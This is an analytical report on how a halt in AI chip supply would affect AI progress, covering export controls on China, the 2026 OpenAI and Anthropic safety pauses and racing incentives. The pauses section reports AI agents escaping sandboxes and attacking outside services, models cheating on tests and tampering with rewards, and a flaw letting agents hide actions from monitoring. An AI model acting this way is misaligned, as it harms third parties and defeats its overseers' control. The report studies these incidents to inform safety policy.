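These estimates largely don't account for the possibility that some algorithms help more as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the older design at the training scale of 2017, and 352 times at the scale of 2023. That increase needed no new invention. They calculate that a developer who only kept enlarging one modern design would appear to improve its algorithms by 63% a year when compared with the older design, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

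If training compute had stopped growing in 2017, developers would have achieved only the 77-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including those in the chip supply chain, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* found evidence against scale dependence. It tested whether newer methods gained more from each increase in scale than older ones did, and found almost no effect. But the test looked for a gradual change, and might have missed a single jump when the field moved to Transformers. Ho now gives scale dependence a good deal of weight, even though the case for it relies on a long extrapolation.

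Gains from better training data may depend less on scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, from September 2026, describes an experiment that combined model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a small scale, 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains overlapped, so together they made training about 15 times as efficient, not the 44 times that multiplying them would give. This is a factor of 1.57 a year, about half the rate in the 2024 study.

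Researchers could continue this kind of data work during a cutoff, because they can test a new selection of text on small models. But most of the improvement came from filtering the same web pages more carefully, which cannot continue indefinitely, and large models may benefit less from it. New problems for reinforcement learning might be a better source of progress, though training on them also takes chips. The experiment also understates the value of better designs, which mainly helped by letting developers use more compute without training runs breaking down. That benefit would be worth little while compute was fixed.

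A freeze could also stop researchers from recognising good ideas. Some methods look unimpressive in small tests and work well only in large ones. Others look promising in small tests but disappoint in large ones, as Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has found. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. If compute had stopped growing in 2019, researchers could have tried the idea behind o1 and given up on it.

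## Chinese developers under export controls

Nobody has ever stopped the world's supply of new accelerators, but the United States has tried to stop China's since October 2022. After four years of this partial cutoff, the best Chinese models are still only months behind the American ones. This doesn't establish that frontier AI can do without new chips, because Chinese developers had more chips than the rules suggest and could learn from American companies whose own supply kept growing.

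### What each round blocked

The first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, blocked sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 and of equipment for making advanced chips. They covered only chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which computes as fast as an H100 but has slower links. On 17 October 2023, the US Commerce Department closed this gap by replacing the test of link speed with one of computing power relative to chip size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The department also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them.

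Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 for China. According to a Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews, Washington banned the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July. Beijing then stopped its largest technology companies from buying another Nvidia product made for China. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to almost nothing within a few years.

| Date | Newly restricted | Newly allowed |
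|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100, H100, advanced chipmaking equipment | |
| October 2023 | H800 and similar chips, more equipment | |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory | |
| April 2025 | H20 | |
| July 2025 | | H20 |
| January 2026 | | H200, case by case |
| November 2026 | Large-scale use of US chips in foreign data centres | |

The table leaves out the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have required licences for chip exports worldwide, with exemptions for some allies and small orders (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). The government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

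The H200 computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. It is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026). President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including a 25% tariff, testing in the United States, and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity sold for use in the United States.

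By May, Washington had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, 2026). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. By then, each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

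Beijing became the main obstacle to H200 sales in China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s. At the end of 2026, Nvidia is allowed to sell them to approved Chinese customers but is not doing so, and Beijing has let in only a small fraction of those already made.

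### How much compute they had anyway

About 10% of the world's new AI compute has gone to China since 2022. About 16 million H100-equivalents may have been running worldwide at the end of 2025, so China's share would have been about 1.6 million, slightly less than the 1.7 million OpenAI had alone. China's chips also had to serve its cloud companies, shops and social media feeds, so no Chinese developer could have come close to OpenAI's fleet. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have increased China's total by more than a third.

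Some of this compute came from legal purchases. Companies could buy H800s for about seven months in 2023, before the second round of controls, and they kept using them afterwards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on H800s, for example. The H20 added less compute than you would expect from its sales figures, because it takes six H20s to match one H200. Big companies have also turned to Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a newer graphics card that complies with the rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to CNA.

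Huawei made roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. That would equal about 800,000 H100s if its chips were as powerful as the average, but they are weaker, so the true figure is lower. The developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) has opened a one-gigawatt data centre without any Nvidia chips (BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026)), although the announced power capacity doesn't show how many chips are installed. Chinese chips are easier to use for inference than for training, and DeepSeek reportedly spent much of 2025 trying to train a model on Huawei chips without success. Beijing's reported policy is to use scarce H200s for training and domestic chips for inference.

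Renting chips abroad may have mattered as much as buying them. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies train models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The rule of November 2026 targets this practice by requiring a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will give a Chinese company access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

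A forecast by the investment bank Jefferies gives a rough indication of the amount of rented compute. Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). A one-gigawatt data centre with about 500,000 accelerators costs $38 billion, including the building, so the lost sales would amount to well over half a million accelerators, most of them more powerful than an H100. This is an upper estimate of what Chinese companies would have rented, because the rule also makes it harder to sell to other customers in five countries. Nvidia expects to lose no revenue, because other buyers are waiting for the chips.

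The amount of smuggling is the hardest figure to estimate. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Prices suggest that smugglers meet only part of the demand. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s sold through unofficial channels in mainland China cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times as much as a year earlier.

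Chinese developers were therefore short of chips, but their supply never stopped. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, the research firm Rhodium Group concludes that the controls keep China's total compute well below America's and that smuggling, renting and copying American models only partly make up for this. It reports that leading Chinese developers have repeatedly named access to compute as a core constraint. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has called the chip controls the company's biggest obstacle. Developers have some reason to exaggerate the shortage, since they can use it to excuse weaker models, but the prices support their claims.

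### How far behind they are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. In 2026 this is a fair way to compare China with the United States, because Chinese developers make the best open-weight models and American developers make the best closed ones.

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it identified the latest record-setting model that was not clearly better than the best open-weight model on the Capabilities Index. Requiring the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the older model would raise the average lag to six months. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The increase does not establish that China fell further behind, because Meta released some of the best open-weight models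 in the earlier period.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability, using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on tests in several fields.

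| Test | Model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | Best open-weight model each day | 4, or 6 if it must score higher |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
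| CAISI, several fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |

The shorter estimates of the lag are probably too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, since developers can train only for tests they have seen. Adjusting Epoch AI's four-month estimate by that factor gives nearly eight months, which matches CAISI's figure. Epoch AI's comparison also omits some of the best models from American companies, which keep them private.

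AISI warns that its results do not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026, which they have not done so far. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, it did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

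### Better models from small training runs

Chinese developers are much further behind in training compute than in capability. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than a quarter of what GPT-4 used three years earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. GPT-5, which came out five and a half months before Kimi K2.5, scored 150 and used 11 times as much compute. At the normal growth rate for frontier training runs, that is a compute lead of about 18 months.

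The leading Chinese training runs for which Epoch AI has good estimates have also grown slowly. DeepSeek's V3 used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2024, and Kimi K2.5's run 13 months later was only 1.8 times as large. (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative.) Over the same period, the best score among these models rose by 15 points, about as fast as the frontier.

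This is a rough test of the frozen-compute illustration. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 4.5 points per doubling of efficiency, 15 points equal a tenfold increase in effective compute. The larger training run accounts for 1.8-fold of this, leaving an almost sixfold gain from better methods, or about fivefold a year. In the illustration, algorithms that had been improving three- to fivefold a year would improve only 2.1- to 3.7-fold in the first frozen year.

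Chinese developers did better than the illustration implies, but they had two advantages that a worldwide freeze would remove. Chips kept arriving, so their compute for experiments was not frozen. They also adopted reasoning models in 2025, after OpenAI had shown that the idea worked.

DeepSeek's progress after that step was less impressive. Between its updated R1 of May 2025 and V3.2 in December, it gained about four points with almost no increase in training compute, while the frontier gained about six. Both of DeepSeek's scores are uncertain by several points, so the difference could be due to chance.

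### Learning from a frontier that keeps moving

A developer behind the frontier can save a great deal of compute by learning from those ahead. Published papers describe methods that already work, so it can skip many failed experiments, and open-weight models give it a starting point. It can also distil a rival's model. Rhodium Group notes allegations that Chinese developers have done this to American models on an industrial scale. Even a product announcement helps, because it shows which compute-intensive ideas are worth trying.

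The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. A developer that trains its model on another model's outputs can copy only what that model will produce, and American companies restrict the help their models give with cyberattacks. If so, the lag should be shorter for abilities that a model displays freely in its answers than for those that a developer has to build for itself.

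Because Chinese developers learn from frontier models, the length of their lag is also a poor measure of how much a chip shortage hinders them. Suppose a Chinese developer always reaches an American model's level six months later. While American models gain 15 points a year, the Chinese developer's models also gain 15, whatever happens to its own chip supply. If a worldwide cutoff then slows the Americans to 5 points a year, the Chinese developer can continue at its old pace for a few months by catching up with existing models. After that it has nobody to copy and must run its own experiments, including the ones that fail.

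### Two readings

On one reading, the controls barely slowed Chinese developers, who found enough chips through other routes, used them more efficiently, and reached each new level of capability within about half a year of American developers. Beijing's refusal of 600,000 H200s fits this view, since a government that thought its developers were badly held back would presumably have accepted the chips. If so, a worldwide cutoff might do little more than push developers everywhere to use chips as efficiently as DeepSeek does.

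On the other reading, the controls slowed China's own research substantially, but drawing on American progress hid the effect. The high prices, the developers' complaints and the longer lags on private tests and the hardest cyber tasks are all consistent with this reading. Beijing may also have accepted weaker models for a few years to build up its own chip industry. If this reading is right, a worldwide cutoff would slow the frontier much more than China's short lag suggests.

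No measurement cleanly separates the effect of export controls from other causes of Chinese developers' lag, because nobody knows how these developers would have done with all the chips they wanted. They might have caught up completely, or stayed behind for lack of money or experienced staff. The controls also take effect slowly. Developers could use chips they bought in 2023 for years, and restrictions on chipmaking equipment don't affect domestic chip supply until new factories would have opened.

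The second reading is the better guide to a worldwide cutoff, even if the controls did little damage, because most of what helped China would disappear. Developers could not rent new chips abroad or smuggle them in if nobody was making them, and there would be no well-supplied leader to learn from. American companies would, however, start with far more accelerators than Chinese companies have ever had, so they would not have to shrink their training runs to the size of Chinese ones.

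On either reading, China's experience shows that developers with relatively few chips can match an existing model within months, using perhaps a tenth of the compute. During a cutoff, companies behind the frontier could therefore keep catching up even if the leaders had slowed down.

The November 2026 rule may provide a better test. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips in early 2027, models they train after that should fall further behind on private benchmarks, provided the companies' own compute matters as much as the second reading implies. The result would be hard to interpret if Beijing released the H200s from Hong Kong at the same time.

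## What the laboratory pauses of 2026 show about using time for safety

A chip shortage slows developers whether or not they want to slow down. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to stop parts of their work to fix safety and security problems. These pauses lasted only weeks, and neither company stopped developing AI altogether. But the pauses are the best evidence so far of what developers do with extra time and what else they need to make it useful.

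### What stopped, and why

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and of four other services, according to Fortune (2026). In its first pause, OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let this work resume in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

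A second pause began about three weeks later, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

Anthropic had started earlier, before any such incident came to light. By early April, its security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and stopped work on most new product features. That month it also froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train.

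On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, because an outside organisation's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

No incident prompted the latest delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

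| Developer and start | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments | About a month | Anthropic re-certifies each repaired environment |
| Anthropic, April | Most new product features and some research | Until early summer for most teams | Each team meets strict exit criteria |
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
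| OpenAI, summer | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | A working automatic monitor, plus manual review for some |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

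A lot of work continued during the pauses. OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and developing products during its August pause, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic's small-scale research is continuing during the current delay. Both companies also chose when to pause. In February, Anthropic withdrew its general commitment to pause if its models became too capable for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

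### What the companies did with the time

Much of the work was security engineering. OpenAI separated its research systems from each other and from the internet. Before July, it mainly monitored the uses it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to stop the activity.

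During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and escaped from their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it restarted training, and by November it had decided to train frontier models without live internet access, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

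Anthropic's April freeze dealt with problems in training itself. The company was producing new training environments faster than it could check them, and some of them rewarded models for cheating. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged various faults in more than 10% of the environments in use, and put those environments back only after repairing them.

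It is harder to say how much safer this made the models. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra extremely difficult hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running research projects, including changes to pretraining, so a two-week pause probably explains little of the difference.

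The pauses also left gaps. OpenAI's September incident came only 23 days after it restarted its largest run under the new requirements. Anthropic admits that its spring security campaign overlooked tests run by outside organisations, where the incidents it reported in July took place. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses that they had found in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

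The pauses gave laboratories a few weeks, which was enough to repair many known faults and find some new ones. They are much weaker evidence of what developers could do with a year or two on the harder problem of giving a model the right goals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for a race to superintelligence.

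### What a supply shock would provide

Besides time, the companies had a specific problem to fix, people to work on it, frontier models to study and a condition for resuming. A supply shock would leave developers with their frontier models, but it would not automatically give them a specific problem, people to work on it or a condition for resuming.

This safety work depended heavily on capable models. OpenAI needed its strongest models to attack its sandboxes, because weaker ones might have missed the same flaws. To learn what its models would have become without its checks on training environments, Anthropic trained one of its large Opus models on 80 environments that reward cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and interfered with how it earned rewards. Anthropic's released models did nothing so severe. Researchers could continue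 such experiments after chip deliveries stopped, as long as they could get time on existing chips.

A chip supply shock would not direct attention to a safety problem, as the Hugging Face attack did when it showed OpenAI's managers what could go wrong. A blockade of Taiwan would make them think about chips. This may not be a serious obstacle to using the time for safety, since Anthropic began its April and November work without an incident to prompt it, and both companies already know of many unsolved safety problems.

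It is harder to predict whether companies would move staff into safety work during a chip shortage. Anthropic has moved dozens more technical employees into safety and security since the summer, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and is moving over 100 others. Researchers with less compute would get less done, so a company would lose less by reassigning them. But a shortage would also make efficiency improvements more valuable, and the people who are best at running large training jobs are well placed to find them. A company that wanted to keep up with its rivals would probably leave those people where they were.

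The biggest weakness of a supply shock as a pause is that it sets no safety condition for resuming. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks pacing AI means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay. OpenAI could keep its large run on hold until it had met its new requirements, but a supply shock ends when the fabs recover.

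One advantage of a shock over a voluntary pause is that developers cannot end it early. In a voluntary pause, they set their own conditions for resuming and judge for themselves whether they have met them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next training run or will see the new one. It accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company also mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-listing documents, where a false statement would carry legal risk. If a shock stopped TSMC's fabs, anyone could confirm it, and commercial pressure on AI companies would not restart them.

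### The case that any delay helps

Some safety work takes time no matter how many chips a company has. METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI illustrates this, since the repairs still lacked outside confirmation months after they began. Anthropic's environments piled up in the spring because a person had to judge each one that automated checks flagged. If AI development had been slower, the reviewers might have kept up without a freeze. The same applies to companies that need to replace insecure software before hackers get better models.

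Legislation is slower still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei sets out principles for a law on frontier AI, including compulsory risk assessments, outside audits and limits on how quickly companies may use a new model to build the next one. Legislators would have to draft, debate and pass such a law, and regulators would then have to hire people who understood the technology. They could do almost none of this during a two-week pause, but they might make useful progress during a two-year chip shortage.

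Amodei made the general case for delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet's computing. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability and they used that time to advance alignment. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the work he has in mind as operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and testing and evaluation.

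A chip supply shock could provide about as much time as Amodei wants. By the estimates given earlier, a two-year halt in chip production would leave a leading developer 12 to 18 months behind where it would otherwise have been. Amodei doesn't ask for a chip shortage, though, and he rejects a complete stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable.

A two-year halt would also be much longer than anything Anthropic has promised. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable, though it can use it for safety and security research immediately. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from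 dangerously capable AI. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months over six generations, closer to the two-year halt.

Even these totals are upper limits, because a company could continue its research with the previous model during each wait. A 14-day wait would therefore usually delay the next model by less than 14 days. But the waits would come just after a new model appeared, when nobody yet knew how it behaved and researchers most needed time to examine it. A chip shortage would spread the extra time more evenly.

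### When delay is worth most

An open letter in March 2023 called on developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could have said how to use the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He writes that studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" by comparison.

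This fits AI Impacts' view that time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, and it suggests that an early shock would be less useful for safety. If fabs had stopped in 2020, researchers might have spent two more years studying GPT-3 and learned little about why agents cheat on tests or break out of sandboxes. They could have worked on theory, and governments could have started on legislation, but researchers would still have had to find the most important faults after better models arrived.

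Amodei has an obvious interest in concluding that a pause was pointless when his company was catching up with OpenAI and that slowing down makes sense now that it is a leader. Someone could make the same argument every year, since each generation of models looks primitive beside the next. But Anthropic's experiment with the 80 environments supports his argument. A model that could not plan a long attack would not have revealed that rewards for cheating can lead to one. It is unknown whether the lessons carry over to models far more capable than today's, and a delay in 2027 could still be too early for some of the problems that matter most.

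Nobody chooses the date of a supply shock, so its value for safety depends partly on luck. In the AI Futures Model, AI that can replace a company's programmers arrives nine years later if compute is frozen from 2027, but only about one year later if it is frozen from 2029. The earlier shock gives much more time, but most of it comes before the most relevant models exist.

Even the later shock would lengthen the takeoff that follows by about 32 months, giving researchers time to study very capable models before even more capable ones replaced them. If AI Impacts is right about timing, those months would be worth more than several years gained in the early 2020s. But the 32-month estimate comes from a single forecasting model with many uncertain assumptions, and safety researchers would have to compete for chips throughout that time.

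### Safety research needs chips too

A voluntary pause frees the chips that would have run the paused work for other uses. OpenAI put safety and alignment work first when it moved projects to its new, more secure research systems, while a significant number of other Astra projects waited. In a supply shock, developers would have no newly idle chips, and all uses of compute would compete with one another.

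Safety research used to be mostly people thinking and running small tests, but it now takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic is investigating its July incidents partly by rerunning the models many times with small changes to their surroundings, to see which clues they noticed and ignored. OpenAI's simulated attacks require teams of frontier agents, and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors, though that figure varies widely by type of work.

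Whether a shortage gave safety researchers more compute to use would therefore depend on their share of the chips. Suppose a developer has 100 units of R&D compute, gives 10 to safety, and normally quadruples its compute in a year. (At OpenAI, 10% of R&D compute would have been about 87,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.) Suppose too that a dangerous level of capability is one year of normal progress away. If safety keeps its 10% share, its compute will grow from 10 units to 40 over the year and average about 22, so it will use about 22 unit-years of compute before the developer reaches the dangerous level.

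Now suppose chip deliveries stop at the start of the year. The AI Futures Model implies that the developer would need about two years to make the same progress. The table shows what happens if safety's share halves, stays the same or doubles.

| | Safety's units of compute | Years until the dangerous level | Unit-years of safety compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock, 10% share | 10, rising to 40 | 1 | 22 |
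| Shock, share falls to 5% | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Shock, share stays at 10% | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Shock, share rises to 20% | 20 | 2 | 40 |

If safety research keeps the same share of compute, its researchers get twice as much time but slightly less compute in total. This helps work limited by human attention, such as reviewing training environments or drafting a law, but not work limited by chips. If the share falls by half, researchers have less than half the compute they would have had without the shock, and the extra year may not make up for it. If the share doubles, they gain both time and compute, and capability research slows a little more because it loses a ninth of its own chips.

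The break-even share depends on how much the shock slows progress. If the progress takes two years, the share is about 11%. If it takes 3.4 years, the shortest time in the frozen-compute illustration, the share is only 6.4%. A severe slowdown would leave safety researchers better off even if they lost a third of their chips. The example overstates the shock's benefit to safety because it assumes that compute is equally useful whenever researchers use it, while some experiments need many chips at once.

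Monitoring could also use up the safety budget. If 50 of the developer's 100 units went to activity that needed monitoring at OpenAI's 20% rate, monitoring would take all 10 units set aside for safety. Better algorithms might not help, because a developer that needed less compute to run its agents and monitors would probably run more of both. Monitoring keeps current models under control and sometimes reveals new kinds of misbehaviour, but a company that used its whole safety budget on it would have no chips left to study how to align the next model.

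## Whether an unplanned slowdown changes the incentives to race

A company that uses a chip shortage to improve safety could lose its lead to a rival that uses it to improve its models. Governments face the same problem with each other. Whether a shortage would ease the pressure to race depends partly on its cause. An earthquake and a war could stop the same fabs for the same length of time but have very different effects on relations between the countries that need the chips.

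### An earthquake and a war

Suppose all chip production in Taiwan stops for two years, in one case because of an earthquake and in the other because of a Chinese attack. A real earthquake would probably spare some fabs, but assuming equal losses makes it easier to see how the cause affects the incentives to race.

| | Earthquake | War |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for being first | About the same | Larger and more urgent |
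| Time to the finish | Longer | Longer, unless governments pool chips |
| Knowledge of rivals' compute | Probably better | Worse |
| Trust | About the same | Very low |
| Replacement fabs | Insurance against another disaster | A war aim, and a target |

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025) that many people believe the country with the better AI could gain decisive economic and military advantages. An earthquake would not change that belief. In a war, both sides would want those advantages immediately, and the loser could expect worse than a smaller market share. The desire for them might even have helped cause the war, although Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to remain Beijing's main reason for any move against Taiwan. A wartime cutoff would come when the race was already very hostile, whereas an earthquake could come at any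 time.

Either cutoff would leave a leading developer 12 to 18 months behind its previous schedule, by the estimates given earlier. A government at war might recover much of that time by requisitioning chips for a single project. If a developer was already close to its goal when deliveries stopped, it might try to reach it with the chips it had.

Companies can estimate their rivals' compute today, but new chip deliveries soon make the estimates outdated. If an earthquake disrupted deliveries, the estimates would stay accurate for longer. That could also help inspectors, since the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify. But if a war caused the disruption, governments would have good reasons to hide data centres and scatter their chips.

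Trust depends partly on whether states can credibly signal their intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes games in which one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and its rival does not know whether that state would use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. An earthquake that disrupted chip supply would give neither state new evidence about the other's intentions. After an invasion of Taiwan, reassurances from either side would be very hard to believe.

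New fabs can affect the risk of war before they produce anything. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Once it does, cutting off Taiwan would hurt American AI less, so a Chinese government that wanted to hurt American AI would have a reason to act before then. If an earthquake had already idled Taiwan's fabs, an attack would do less of the damage to the world's chip supply that is thought to help deter Beijing, but it would also do less to slow American AI.

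It is unclear which country would have the larger share of compute after a war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that the United States would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, so China would lose its foreign supply too. China's own fabs would be hard to stop without bombing them. If Taiwan's fabs survived, China might demand looser export controls or access to TSMC's or ASML's technology as part of a settlement. The race could then restart with China in a stronger position than before.

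### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rivals give up to win. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

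A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level.

When everyone knows all the capabilities, only the gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to go below *s* − *Δ*, so winning would be worth at most *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. The leader's AI is therefore more dangerous when its lead is smaller or its rival is more hostile.

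Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
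| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
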